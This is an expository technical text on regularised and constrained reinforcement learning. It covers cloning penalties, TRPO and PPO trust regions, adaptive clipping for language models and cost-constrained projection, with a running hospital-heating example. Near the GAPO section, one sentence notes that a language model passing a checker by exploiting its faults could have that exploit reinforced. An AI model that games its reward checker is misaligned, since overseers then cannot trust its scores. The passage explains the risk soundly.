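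Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, gave the two penalties separate weights. Their algorithm, ReBRAC, penalises squared distance from the recorded action, with weight β₁ in the actor's objective and β₂ in the critic's target. It also uses deeper networks, normalisation between the critic's layers and, on some tasks, larger training batches or a discount factor closer to 1.

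"Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning" tuned ReBRAC's penalties on four random seeds and tested on ten new ones, so luck on the tuning seeds could not inflate the scores. It retuned TD3+BC the same way. ReBRAC averaged 81.2 to TD3+BC's 70.3 on 18 locomotion datasets, 76.8 to 28.7 on six maze datasets, and 58.6 to 49.9 on twelve robotic-hand datasets.

Very little of that gain came from the separate weights. Tarasov and colleagues removed one feature at a time and averaged over all three groups:

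| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| ReBRAC | 72.2 |
| One shared weight for both penalties | 71.6 |
| No critic penalty | 71.5 |
| No extra network layer | 61.9 |
| TD3+BC, retuned | 58.3 |
| No normalisation in the critic | 38.0 |
| No actor penalty | 11.4 |

The actor penalty is essential here, and the critic penalty is close to optional. The large effect of normalisation suggests that how the critic generalises also matters, which a penalty on actions does not control. *BRAC+* (Zhang, Kuppannagari and Prasanna, 2021) gives a theoretical reason for this by showing that, under fairly mild assumptions, value estimates can keep rising from one round to the next even though the policy stays within a fixed KL divergence of the behaviour policy. To prevent this, the method also penalises steep slopes in the critic.

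Ordinary choices about network training can also change the gaps between methods. In *The Role of Deep Learning Regularizations on Actors in Offline RL* (Tarasov, Surina and Gulcehre, 2024), penalising large weights in the policy network alone raised the average score of IQL, a rival method, from 60.0 to 66.7. The best combination of regularisation techniques raised the score of an improved version of ReBRAC from 73.5 to 75.4.

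### Copying frequencies or staying within the support

A penalty can discourage unrecorded actions without making the learner copy the frequency of each recorded action. Kumar and colleagues illustrate the difference with a behaviour policy that acts almost at random. Its data may be good enough to identify the best action, but a learner that has to match how often each action occurs in the data will also act almost at random.

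Suppose the logs contain five valve settings in equal proportions and one of them is clearly best. A policy that always chooses it has a KL divergence of ln 5, or 1.61 nats, from the logged behaviour. Under a limit of 0.30 nats, the learner could choose it at most about 55 per cent of the time. A *support constraint* allows any action whose probability under the behaviour policy exceeds a threshold ε, so the learner could choose the best setting every time if ε were below 0.2.

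Fujimoto and colleagues' algorithm, BCQ, lies between a frequency constraint, which matches how often actions appear in the data, and a support constraint, which only requires that they appear. It trains a model to generate actions like those in the data, draws N candidates from it, adjusts each one slightly and takes the one with the highest estimated value. With one candidate, BCQ is close to cloning. An action that makes up 1 per cent of the data has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing among 10 candidates and a 63 per cent chance among 100, so increasing N gradually moves BCQ from a frequency constraint to a support constraint. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, for small deterministic problems, the exact version of BCQ does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state.

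Kumar and colleagues' BEAR algorithm is designed to keep the policy's actions within the support of the data. It compares a few actions from the policy with a few from the data using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance based on how similar the samples are within each group and between the two. With few samples, MMD is rather insensitive to how often each action occurs. BEAR raises the penalty coefficient whenever the MMD exceeds a target.

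When Wu and colleagues ran BEAR at its recommended target, the coefficient kept rising throughout training, which means the policy was almost never within the limit. A fixed coefficient gave slightly better results. KL divergence and Wasserstein distance did about as well as MMD, and distances designed for support matching brought no clear benefit. Wu and colleagues suspect that their data had too little variety to distinguish the approaches, because noise in a robot's movements leads to different states more than to different actions in the same state. Logs from several caretakers who handle the same situation differently would be a better test.

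MMD can fail on that kind of data. Zhang and colleagues constructed a behaviour policy with two separate peaks and fitted a single-peaked policy to it. The MMD was lowest when the single peak lay between the two, where there was almost no data.

Goo and Niekum (2022), in *Know Your Boundaries*, argue for support constraints because good actions may be rare in the data. A KL penalty favours frequent actions and can keep the learner from choosing the rare good ones. They propose a penalty that is zero for actions whose likelihood under an explicit model of the data is above a threshold, and infinite for actions below it.

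The drawback is that rare actions often have poor value estimates, such as the overestimate for the boiler shut-off in the earlier heating example. With any threshold below that action's 1 per cent share, a support constraint would let the controller shut off the boiler on every such morning, whereas a KL penalty with β = 2 kept shut-offs below 4 per cent. Ignoring frequencies is therefore safe only if each allowed action has enough records for a good estimate of its value, which a probability threshold does not ensure.

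### When the data mixes good and bad behaviour

Cloning every record equally pulls the learner towards bad behaviour as strongly as towards good. *Expert or not?* (2025) notes that datasets often mix expert actions with ones irrelevant to the task, and that cloning can then perform poorly. A squared-error penalty pulls the learner towards the average of the recorded actions, because, as *SelfBC* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) shows, the mean squared distance from those actions equals the squared distance from their average plus a constant.

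Suppose one caretaker made 80 per cent of the records and set the valve to −0.5, for a value of 48. A better caretaker made the other 20 per cent and set it to 0.5, for a value of 58. The average setting is −0.3 and the average value is 50. If the critic's estimates lie on a straight line between the two settings, TD3+BC moves the valve 0.25 above the average setting, to −0.05. Neither caretaker used that setting, so the critic's estimate for it is an extrapolation, which the penalty was supposed to prevent.

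*Advantage-weighted cloning* gives better actions more weight. The policy maximises the average over the data of

exp(A(s,a)/β) × ln π(a|s)

The advantages of the two settings are −2 and +8. At β = 5, their weights are 0.67 and 4.95, which raises the better caretaker's share of the total from 20 to 65 per cent. This objective has the same effect as a penalty, although it contains no explicit distance, because it fits the policy to the exponential tilt of the behaviour policy, which is the best policy under a KL penalty. Raising β brings the weights closer to 1 and therefore the policy closer to plain cloning.

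AWAC (Nair and colleagues, 2020) trains its policy this way, so policy updates never push towards an unrecorded action. However, its critic still evaluates the actions the policy would choose in the next state, which may be unrecorded. IQL (Kostrikov and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by training the critic on recorded actions alone. It estimates V(s) with a lopsided squared error that penalises V more for falling below the recorded action values than for exceeding them. If it weights underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates, V in the valve example is 54.9, between the average of 50 and the best recorded value of 58. The learner gets close to the value of the best recorded action without searching over actions missing from the data.

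The weights are only as reliable as the advantage estimates. The policy can combine good actions from different records, but in a given state it cannot improve on the best recorded action. A policy with a single peak would still average the two caretakers' habits and centre on 0.15.

A policy that can represent several habits at once avoids that averaging. Goo and Niekum modelled the data with a score-based generative model, which is related to image diffusion models and turns random noise into an action through many small corrections. Maximising the critic's estimate through all those corrections is slow and can be unstable. *Flow Q-Learning* (Park, Li and Levine, 2025) trains a similar multi-step policy by cloning alone, then trains a separate one-step policy to maximise the critic's estimate. The penalty is the squared difference between the two policies' outputs from the same random input.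 Inputs that the clone maps to −0.5 pull the valve towards −0.5, and the others pull it towards 0.5, so none pull it towards the middle. But 80 per cent of inputs still pull towards the worse caretaker, because the clone reproduces each habit as often as it appears in the data.

Liu and colleagues' method, SelfBC, instead lets the reference policy change during training. They first train a policy with an ordinary cloning penalty and copy it. They then continue training with a penalty on distance from the copy, which they slowly update as a running average of the learner's parameters. This lets the learner move away from bad behaviour in small steps. On six datasets from mediocre or partly trained policies, SelfBC averaged 83.2, compared with the published 63.1 for TD3+BC. Over all twelve datasets, including expert ones, the averages were 94.1 and 82.7.

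As with any moving reference, the policy's total distance from the data has no fixed limit. When Liu and colleagues made the reference copy follow the policy faster, the policy moved away from the data faster, and its score fell once it had gone too far. Their guarantee of nearly steady improvement includes a term for the distance between the current reference and the behaviour policy. They treat this term as constant within each update, but it grows as the reference drifts, so the guarantee weakens as training continues.

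### Choosing the weight without online tests

The hospital has to choose a penalty coefficient before it runs the new controller. Wu and colleagues found that the critic's estimate of how well a policy will do, the obvious guide for this choice, was not a good indicator of true performance, even when the estimates looked reasonable. In the earlier heating example, too, weakening the penalty kept raising the estimated reward even as the true reward fell.

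Researchers mostly avoid the problem in benchmarks by testing in the simulator. Tarasov and colleagues measured how much this helps by calculating the best policy's expected score when someone picks settings at random from the search range and tries a given number of the resulting policies online.

| Tasks | Method | One policy | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | TD3+BC | 49.8 | 67.8 |
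| | IQL | 65.0 | 72.9 |
| | ReBRAC | 62.0 | 74.8 |
| Mazes | TD3+BC | 6.9 | 15.5 |
| | IQL | 29.8 | 48.7 |
| | ReBRAC | 67.9 | 78.3 |
| Robotic hand | TD3+BC | 23.6 | 46.4 |
| | IQL | 53.1 | 53.9 |
| | ReBRAC | 44.1 | 57.8 |

With five trials, ReBRAC leads on all three groups, but with a single untested policy, IQL leads on two of them. On the robotic hand, IQL's score hardly depends on its settings. For the hospital, each trial would mean running a possibly bad controller on real wards, so the left-hand column is more relevant. A designer who knows something about good settings should do better than a random pick. For TD3+BC, Fujimoto and Gu found practically no difference between α = 2 and α = 3, though performance began to fall on some tasks at α = 1 and α = 4.

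Even with a well-chosen weight, the resulting policy can still perform inconsistently. Fujimoto and Gu ran each final policy for ten episodes and found that, for every offline method they tested, the worst episode often scored far below the average. Scores also changed considerably between evaluations near the end of training, so the result depended on when training stopped. Both problems were much smaller when the same base algorithm trained online.

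### Demonstrations that fade out during online learning

A learner that can also act will eventually collect better evidence than the demonstrations, and a permanent cloning term then limits its improvement. In the valve example, TD3+BC would stay at −0.05 even with a perfect critic, and the cloning weight would have to fall to less than a third of its original value before the valve reached the better caretaker's setting. Several methods therefore reduce the weight over time.

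DAPG (Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2017) was developed for a simulated robotic hand. It starts from a cloned policy and follows the sum of two gradients:

Σ A(s,a) ∇ ln π(a|s) over the learner's own experience, plus Σ wₖ ∇ ln π(a|s) over the demonstrations

The first sum makes actions with a positive advantage more likely, and the second makes demonstrated actions more likely. The weight at update k is wₖ = c dᵏ A_max, where A_max is the largest advantage in the learner's current experience, c is a constant and d is slightly below 1. The factor A_max keeps the demonstrations on the same scale as the learner's own experience. At d = 0.95, dᵏ halves about every 14 updates and is below 1 per cent after 100.

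*Kickstarting Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Schmitt and colleagues, 2018) uses a trained teacher policy instead of recorded demonstrations. The penalty is the cross-entropy between the action probabilities of the teacher, μ, and those of the learner, π. It differs from KL(μ‖π) only by an amount that the learner cannot change. The penalty applies in whatever states the learner visits, which is an advantage over recordings because the teacher can still guide the learner after a mistake leads it to a state that no demonstration covers. The penalty's weight can follow a fixed schedule or be tuned by population-based training, in which several learners run in parallel and the weaker ones periodically copy the settings of the stronger ones.

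If the cloning term fades too early, the learner can lose the skill before its own rewards are frequent enough to maintain it. Suppose a task takes ten correct steps and gives a reward only at the end. A cloned policy that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time succeeds in 35 per cent of attempts. If noisy early updates reduce that to 70 per cent per step, it succeeds in fewer than 3 per cent, which leaves almost no successes to learn from. If the term fades too late, it preserves the demonstrator's mistakes and uses training time to imitate behaviour that the learner could already improve.

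The right penalty schedule depends on the task. In their online tests, Tarasov and colleagues removed ReBRAC's critic penalty and gradually halved its actor penalty, without tuning this schedule for any task. The average score on four robotic-hand tasks rose from 24 to 100, but in one of the two largest mazes the score fell from 47 to 40.

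## Trust regions: limiting the size of each update

A learner that keeps collecting data can move far from its starting policy, because new experience will correct many of its mistakes. But one bad update could ruin the policy before that happens, so trust-region methods limit how far each update can move the policy from the previous version.

### Why a large update can mislead the learner

The first section's formula for the exact gain from replacing policy μ with policy π is the *performance difference identity*. It averages the advantage A^μ(s,a) over the new policy's occupancy measure and divides by 1 − γ. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, give a short proof and credit the identity to Kakade and Langford (2002). The advantage of the action at step t is the average of rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), where V is the old policy's value function. When we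 sum these terms along a run of the new policy, weighting each by γᵗ, the value of every state after s₀ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. This leaves the run's return minus V(s₀), which averages to J(π) − J(μ) over many runs.

The learner has data only from the old policy, so it estimates the gain by averaging over the old policy's states instead of the new one's. Adding this estimated gain to J(μ) gives the *surrogate* L(π), an estimate of the new return. At π = μ, L and J have the same value and the same slope, so a small enough step that raises L also raises J. This does not determine how small the step has to be.

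Suppose the hospital building is warm after an hour of heating and cool after an hour with the boiler off. Shutting off the boiler for an hour earns 1 for saved fuel if the building is warm, and −5 if it is already cool, because the wards get cold. Heating earns 0. The controller has no thermometer, so it can adjust only the probability p of shutting off the boiler each hour. With γ = 0.99 and a warm start, its return is 100p − 594p².

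At p = 1 per cent, a shut-off has an advantage of +0.93 in a warm building and −5.0 in a cool one. Under the old policy, the building is cool only 1 per cent of the time, so the surrogate gives the harmful case almost no weight.

| Shut-off probability | Share of time cool | Estimated return L | True return J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (old policy) | 1% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 5% | 5% | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 10% | 10% | 8.9 | 4.1 |
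| 20% | 20% | 17.7 | −3.8 |
| 50% | 50% | 44.1 | −98.5 |

The advantages in this example are exact, so a better critic would not reduce the error. All of the error comes from using the old policy's states, and it equals 594 times the square of the change in p. Halving the step halves the estimated gain but cuts the error to a quarter.

### Mixing in a little of the new policy

Kakade and Langford's *conservative policy iteration* uses this difference between the gain and the error. The learner finds the policy π′ with the highest surrogate, then moves only a fraction α of the way towards it:

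π(a|s) = (1 − α) μ(a|s) + α π′(a|s)

In the slightly simplified form that Schulman and colleagues give, the new policy's return satisfies

J(π) ≥ L(π) − [2εγ/(1 − γ)²] α²

where ε is the largest average advantage of π′ in any state, ignoring its sign. The gain in L is proportional to α and the subtracted term to α². If π′ improves on the old policy by the surrogate, some small α therefore guarantees a real improvement.

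That α can be very small. In the heating example, π′ always shuts off the boiler and ε is 5.0. The guarantee is strongest at α = 0.00044, which raises the shut-off probability from 1 per cent to 1.04 per cent, whereas the best shut-off probability is 8.4 per cent.

Finding the right α is also hard. *Cautious Policy Programming* (Zhu, Kitamura and Matsubara, 2021) uses a refined version of the bound, in which the best α depends on the largest difference between the two policies in any state and the largest difference in average advantage between any two states. Computing these requires a search over every state and action, so researchers had applied such methods only to small problems. Even on balancing a pole on a cart, a standard beginner's task, a leading method of this kind did worse than an ordinary optimiser with no guarantee. Zhu and colleagues avoid the search by adding KL and entropy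 terms to the reward, which limits how far successive policies can differ.

### TRPO: from a guarantee to a usable limit

Mixtures are awkward for neural networks, since the average of two networks' action probabilities is generally not something one network of the same size can reproduce. Schulman and colleagues extended the guarantee to any pair of policies:

J(π) ≥ L(π) − [4εγ/(1 − γ)²] α²

Now α is the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state, and ε is the largest absolute advantage of any single action.

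The proof compares the two policies when they run with the same random numbers, so that they choose the same action at least a fraction 1 − α of the time. The surrogate correctly accounts for their first disagreement. Its error comes from later disagreements, and the chance of two disagreements is of order α². Likewise, in the heating example, only a second shut-off in a row does harm. The factor (1 − γ)² appears because the chance of an earlier disagreement grows with every step, and the bound adds up the possible error over all steps.

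The square of total variation is at most the KL divergence, so the learner can maximise

L(π) − C × the largest KL(μ‖π) in any state, where C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)²

If the advantages are exact, the return never falls from one update to the next. Leaving the policy unchanged gives a score of exactly J(μ), so the highest-scoring policy scores at least J(μ), and its true return is at least its score.

At γ = 0.99, C is 39,600 times ε. In the heating example, the best step under this penalty raises shut-offs from 1 per cent to about 1.0004 per cent. Schulman and colleagues therefore gave up the theoretical penalty and set a limit δ on the divergence instead. They also replaced the largest divergence over states with the average, because a separate limit for every state would be impractical. The resulting algorithm is TRPO (trust region policy optimisation):

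maximise L(π) subject to average KL(μ‖π) ≤ δ

Both changes remove the guarantee of steady improvement. On the pole-balancing task, the only problem small enough to test both kinds of limit, limiting the largest divergence led to somewhat slower learning than limiting the average, but the results were otherwise much the same.

### One TRPO update

The learner first runs its current policy and estimates each action's value from the discounted rewards that followed. It then updates the network in four steps.

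1. It computes g, the gradient of the surrogate with respect to the network's parameters.
2. It approximates the KL divergence for a small parameter change x as ½ xᵀFx. The matrix F, known as the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly each combination of parameter changes affects the action probabilities. There is no linear term because the divergence is at its minimum, zero, when nothing changes.
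3. It solves Fx = g for a direction x, then multiplies x by √(2δ / xᵀFx), which puts the approximate divergence exactly at δ.
4. It checks the proposed policy against the actual surrogate and the actual average divergence. If the surrogate has not improved or the divergence exceeds δ, it shrinks the step and tries again.

The third step differs from plain gradient ascent, which limits the change in the parameters. A small parameter change can alter behaviour a lot in one direction and hardly at all in another, and F corrects for this. For the network of 33,500 parameters that Schulman and colleagues used on video games, F would have more than a billion entries. They avoid building it by using an iterative method, which finds x from about ten products of F with a vector. These products can be computed from a tenth of the data.

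The heating controller shows why the final check matters. Suppose its one parameter is the log-odds of a shut-off, starting at p = 1 per cent with δ = 0.01. The scaled step raises p to 4.0 per cent. The quadratic approximation gives a divergence of 0.01 nats, but the actual divergence is 0.017, which exceeds δ, so the learner rejects the step. Halving the step gives p = 2.0 per cent and a divergence of 0.003. This is below δ and the surrogate has improved, so the learner accepts the smaller step, and the true return rises from 0.94 to 1.77. Schulman and colleagues report that without this check, the algorithm occasionally took large steps that caused a catastrophic drop in performance.

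"Trust Region Policy Optimization" tested TRPO on simulated swimming, hopping and walking robots with δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99. The most informative comparison was with the *natural gradient*, which moves in the same direction but uses a fixed penalty coefficient instead of a fixed divergence. Even after tuning, that method never learned to hop or walk forwards, while TRPO learned all the tasks. Results on seven Atari video games were mixed. TRPO matched an earlier method, deep Q-learning, at Pong, but scored at most 34 at Breakout, where deep Q-learning had scored 168.

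### PPO's clipped ratio

PPO dispenses with F and the line search. It puts the restriction into the objective itself, which ordinary gradient ascent can then maximise. For a recorded action with advantage A and likelihood ratio ρ = π(a|s)/μ(a|s), the objective is

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) × A)

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. With the common clip width c = 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2. The table shows the objective for an action with an advantage of +2 and for one with an advantage of −2.

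| Ratio ρ | Objective, A = +2 | Push on the ratio | Objective, A = −2 | Push on the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | up | −1.6 | none |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | up | −1.8 | down |
| 1.1 | 2.2 | up | −2.2 | down |
| 1.5 | 2.4 | none | −3.0 | down |

The objective gives no further reward for making a good action more likely once its probability has risen by 20 per cent, or for making a bad action less likely once its probability has fallen by 20 per cent. The minimum matters when an action's probability has moved the wrong way. If a bad action has become 50 per cent more likely, the objective still pushes its probability down, whereas clipping alone would give no incentive to lower it. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tried clipping without the minimum in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* and found that it performed extremely badly.

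They also showed that clipping does not keep the ratio inside the range. The objective is flat outside the range, so it provides no gradient to bring the ratio back. Because all the actions share one network, an update that makes one action more likely can move another action's ratio further out. Across their benchmark tasks, the gradient pointed in a direction that would move the ratio further out for 25 to 45 per cent of samples. The largest ratios exceeded 4 on almost every task, compared with the nominal limit of 1.2. Clipping also has no effect on the first gradient step of an update, because every ratio then equals 1.

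Even a strict limit on the recorded action's probability ratio would not limit the KL divergence, because the probabilities of the other actions can still change. Suppose the old policy μ leaves the heating unchanged 70 per cent of the time, turns it down 29 per cent and shuts off the boiler 1 per cent. In some state, the data contain only the action of leaving the heating unchanged. The new policy π could keep that action at 70 per cent but cut turning the heating down to 0.1 per cent and raise shutting off the boiler to 29.9 per cent. The recorded action's ratio would be exactly 1, but KL(μ‖π) would be 1.6 nats, 160 times TRPO's usual limit. The divergence grows without bound as the new policy's probability of turning the heating down approaches zero.

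As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose Truly PPO, which measures the KL divergence in each state and penalises it once it exceeds a threshold. Unlike clipping, this penalty pulls the policy back. Truly PPO improved both final performance and learning speed on their tasks. Wang and colleagues also found in their experiments that clipping helped keep the policy stable, even though it failed to enforce its nominal limit. They offer this in answer to Ilyas and colleagues (2018), who argued that PPO owes its success mainly to implementation details.

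### How much the guarantee is worth

TRPO's steady-improvement theorem does not cover the average-KL limit that practical algorithms use. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved a weaker result that does. Their algorithm, CPO, adds limits on safety costs to a trust region, but the bound applies to the trust region alone. If an update maximises the surrogate within an average divergence of δ, the return can fall by at most

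√(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²

Here ε is the new policy's largest average advantage in any state, ignoring sign, whereas TRPO's ε is the largest advantage of any single action. In the proof, leaving the policy unchanged gives a surrogate gain of zero, so the chosen update's surrogate gain is at least zero. Any loss in performance must therefore come from the change in which states the policy visits, and the limit on divergence bounds that change.

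At γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the bound is about 1,400. With rewards between 0 and 1, the return is at most 100, so the bound is fourteen times the largest possible loss and gives no useful guarantee. Reducing the bound to 1 would require a δ of about 5 in a billion. A controller that shuts off the boiler 1 per cent of the time could then raise that to only 1.001 per cent in one update.

Long horizons are the main reason the bound is so loose. With the same δ and ε, the bound is below the maximum return only if γ is less than about 0.88, which corresponds to looking roughly eight steps ahead.

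Averaging the divergence over states loosens the bound further, because it allows a large change in a rare state and therefore a large ε. If the divergence were at most 0.01 in *every* state and all advantages were between −1 and 1, ε could be at most 0.14. The bound would drop to 198, still more than the maximum return. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 would then require δ = 0.00005, which is ten thousand times looser than before but still 200 times tighter than the usual setting.

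Small steps work much better in practice than these figures imply, because the bound must also hold in environments where one departure from the old policy puts the learner in the worst possible state permanently. In most environments, a departure does less harm or can be reversed. In the hospital, for example, an hour of heating undoes the effect of a single shut-off.

Suppose the shut-off probability is 8 per cent, just below the best setting. The surrogate is still higher with more shut-offs, so a TRPO update raises the probability to 10.1 per cent. The true return falls from 4.20 to 4.03. The bound for this update allows a loss of up to 164, about a thousand times the actual loss. The next batch of data comes from the new policy, under which the building is cool more often. The surrogate is now higher with fewer shut-offs, so the following update lowers the probability.

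A very large step can leave the learner unable to recover. If a walking robot's policy changes so much that it falls over at once, the next batch of data contains almost nothing about walking. Limiting the step makes it more likely that a mistake will show up in the data while the learner can still correct it. This helps in practice, but the bound cannot give a hospital the assurance it needs before running a new controller.

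### Small steps can still lead far away

Limiting the size of each update does not limit the total change. At 0.01 nats per update, about 20 updates can raise the shut-off probability from 1 per cent to 99 per cent. The individual divergences add up to only 0.2 nats, but the last policy is 4.5 nats from the first. PPO's clipping has the same weakness even when every ratio stays in range, since 22 successive increases of a fifth raise a probability of 1 per cent to 55 per cent. A limit of 0.01 nats from the original policy would keep the shut-off probability below about 3 per cent, however long training lasted.

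The learner needs this drift to find a much better policy. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) considers updates that keep every likelihood ratio between 2 − C and C, for some C between 1 and 2. It proves that with finitely many states and actions, exact advantages, and a starting policy that gives every action some probability, the return never falls and the policy converges to the best possible one. At C = 1.2, each update can change an action's probability by at most a fifth, but the final policy is still the same wherever the learner starts. If the reward is wrong, the learner converges to the best policy for that wrong reward.

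If every update improved the policy, the learner would stay above its baseline. But advantage estimates contain errors, so some updates can lower the return, and small losses can accumulate. Fifty updates that each lose 0.1 reduce the return by 5, and TRPO never compares the resulting policy with the one it started from. Protecting a baseline requires either a separate check against it or a penalty for distance from it, like the one language-model developers often add to PPO.

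### Using PPO on recorded data

Drift is more dangerous when the learner cannot collect new data. *Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization* (Zhuang, Lei and colleagues, 2023) applies PPO's objective to a fixed dataset. The method clones the behaviour policy, then improves the clone through a series of clipped updates. Every update uses states from the dataset, whereas online PPO would use states visited by the latest policy. This mismatch adds an error term to the bound on each update's gain, and the term grows with the distance between the current policy and the clone.

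To contain this, they shrink the clip width by 4 per cent at each of the first 200 training steps, after which it is about 0.03 per cent of its original size and the policy can barely move. On two datasets from a hopping robot, the ratio between the learned policy and the clone stayed within the original clip range when the width shrank, but could leave that range when the width was fixed. The experiments showed this, but the schedule does not guarantee it, because the successive widths add up to about 25 times the first one. The rate of shrinking also matters, since on one of these datasets performance could collapse during training when the width was constant or shrank by 10 per cent per step.

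The scores below are averages over D4RL datasets, alongside cloning and two of the offline methods from the previous section.

| Tasks | Cloning | TD3+BC | IQL | Behaviour PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (9 datasets) | 61.7 | 75.3 | 76.9 | 83.4 |
| Robotic hand (8) | 16.5 | 6.5 | 14.8 | 36.4 |
| Mazes (6) | 40.8 | 27.3 | 63.0 | 80.6 |

The maze comparison favours behaviour PPO, because in the four larger mazes its clone learned only from successful attempts. A version that always stayed close to the original clone also beat plain cloning. It did consistently worse than the version that could move away in stages, so some drift helped even offline.

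Zhuang and colleagues found that keeping the behaviour policy's advantages worked better than re-estimating them for each new policy. Those advantages become outdated as the policy changes, but re-estimating them from old data introduced larger errors. Their algorithm also accepts a new policy only if its return J is higher than the current one's. The hospital could not measure J without running the controller, and estimating it from the logs would reintroduce the critic's errors.

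### When the learner's view of the world also changes

A neural network usually turns observations into a compact internal representation before it chooses an action. Delgrange and colleagues point out that training can make this representation unsuitable for a new policy. Suppose two states, one common and one rare, look alike to the network because the current policy does equally well in both. An action that is excellent in the common state may be disastrous in the rare one. If the learner discovers the benefit before the harm and starts taking that action in both states, its return can fall.

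DeepSPI learns a model that predicts rewards and next states from the internal representation, and subtracts the model's prediction errors from the advantages inside PPO's clipped objective. An earlier method, DeepMDP, adds those errors as a separate training term, which can change the representation and so move the policy outside the permitted range. In a small maze built to show the problem, PPO merged the two critical cells and reached a return of about 4.8, while DeepSPI kept them distinct and reached about 8.

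In tests on 57 Atari games, made less predictable by random starts and a 30 per cent chance of repeating the previous action, DeepSPI scored higher on the combined measures than both PPO and PPO with DeepMDP's extra training terms. Its model also predicted next states more accurately than DeepMDP's. A variant that trained its policy entirely on the model's predictions made progress on several games, but its median score was lower than the other methods'.

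The guarantee for the learned model requires every likelihood ratio to stay below 1/γ, about 1.01 at γ = 0.99, which is much stricter than PPO's usual clipping. As the largest ratio approaches that value, the bound on the model's error grows to infinity. DeepSPI discourages larger ratios as PPO does, so it cannot strictly enforce the condition. The Atari scores are evidence that the method works, but they do not show that the guarantee held during training.

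### Adaptive clipping for language models

Language-model training often uses a variant of PPO in which the model writes several answers to each question and an automatic checker marks each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An answer's advantage is its mark minus the group's average. In a group of eight, a correct answer has an advantage of 7/8 if it is the only correct one, but 1/8 if seven are correct.

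Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization*, argue that a fixed clip width treats these cases too similarly. Under a KL limit, the best policy raises an answer's probability exponentially with its advantage, so a rare correct answer should have more room to grow. Their method, GAPO, sets the upper clip width for a question with c correct answers out of k to

lower width + (maximum width − lower width) × (k − c)/(k − 1)

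One version of GAPO clips the ratio of each *token*, a word fragment that the model writes in a single step, with widths from 0.2 to 0.28. If one answer in eight is correct, each of its tokens can become 28 per cent more likely before clipping starts, compared with about 25 per cent if four are correct. The probability of the complete answer can rise far more, because the changes in its tokens multiply. The formula treats each question separately, although a training batch contains many questions that share one KL limit.

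The main version clips the geometric mean of the token ratios in an answer. The clipping widths are only 0.003 to 0.005, but over 1,000 tokens, a mean ratio of 1.003 makes the complete answer 20 times as likely, and 1.005 makes it nearly 150 times as likely.

A mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained with GAPO, solved 17.9 per cent of problems from the 2024 AIME, a difficult school competition, on the first attempt. Trained with the same method but a fixed upper width of 0.005, it solved 16.2 per cent. Averaged over six mathematics tests, the scores were nearly equal, at 37.9 per cent with GAPO and 37.7 per cent with the fixed width, and GAPO did worse on one of the easier tests. The gain on the AIME problems persisted across three training runs, but most of the other comparisons used a single run and models of at most 3 billion parameters.

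A further experiment by Jia and colleagues supports the explanation. They trained a model with a fixed width until clipping became frequent, then switched it to adaptive widths. The switched model kept more of its ability to solve a problem within many attempts than the model that continued with the fixed width.

GAPO's wider limit is useful only if the checker is right. If one answer in eight passes by exploiting a fault in the checker, it gets the same wide limit as a rare correct solution, so training can reinforce the exploit faster than it could with a fixed width of 0.003.

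## Projecting an update back into an allowed set

A trust region limits how far one update moves the policy, and projection adds a limit on where the policy ends up. The learner first takes a step to increase reward. If the resulting policy is outside a set of allowed policies, the learner moves to the nearest policy inside it. The allowed set might contain the policies near a baseline, the policies that keep some cost low, or only those that meet both conditions.

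We can picture each heating policy as a point on a map. Policies further east turn the heating down more, and policies further north shut off the boiler more often. A wall runs from east to west, and the wards are cold too often under any policy north of it. In this example, reward rises by 3 per unit east and 4 per unit north, and the wall is half a unit north of the current policy. A reward step of length 1 moves the policy 0.6 east and 0.8 north, through the wall. The projection moves it 0.3 south, back to the wall, and keeps all the harmless eastward movement. The estimated gain in reward is 3.8, compared with 3.1 if the original step were shortened to stop at the wall.

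### Limiting cost: PCPO

The usual formal setting is the *constrained Markov decision process*, in which every action has a cost as well as a reward. The learner's problem is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R is the average discounted reward, J_C is the average discounted cost and d is the cost limit. The hospital could reward energy savings and charge a cost of 1 for every hour in which a ward is too cold. At γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 in every hour adds up to 100, so d = 2 allows cold wards about 2 per cent of the time. The limit applies to an average, so one freezing night in an otherwise warm winter might still satisfy it.

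Many methods enforce the limit by multiplying the cost by an adjustable multiplier and subtracting the result from the reward. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) explain in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* why this multiplier tends to oscillate. For a fixed policy, its best value is zero when the average cost is below the limit and the largest permitted value when the cost is above it. Updating the multiplier gradually avoids jumps between these two values, but it can still oscillate because the policy changes in response.

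*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) introduces PCPO, which takes a TRPO step on the reward, then finds the nearest policy whose estimated cost is within the limit. It needs no multiplier. The earlier CPO algorithm handles the trust region and the cost limit in one problem. In the map example, CPO would go 0.87 east and 0.5 north for a gain of 4.6, compared with 3.8 for PCPO. Belouadah and colleagues describe PCPO's update as simpler, with the drawback that it enforces the limit only after the reward step.

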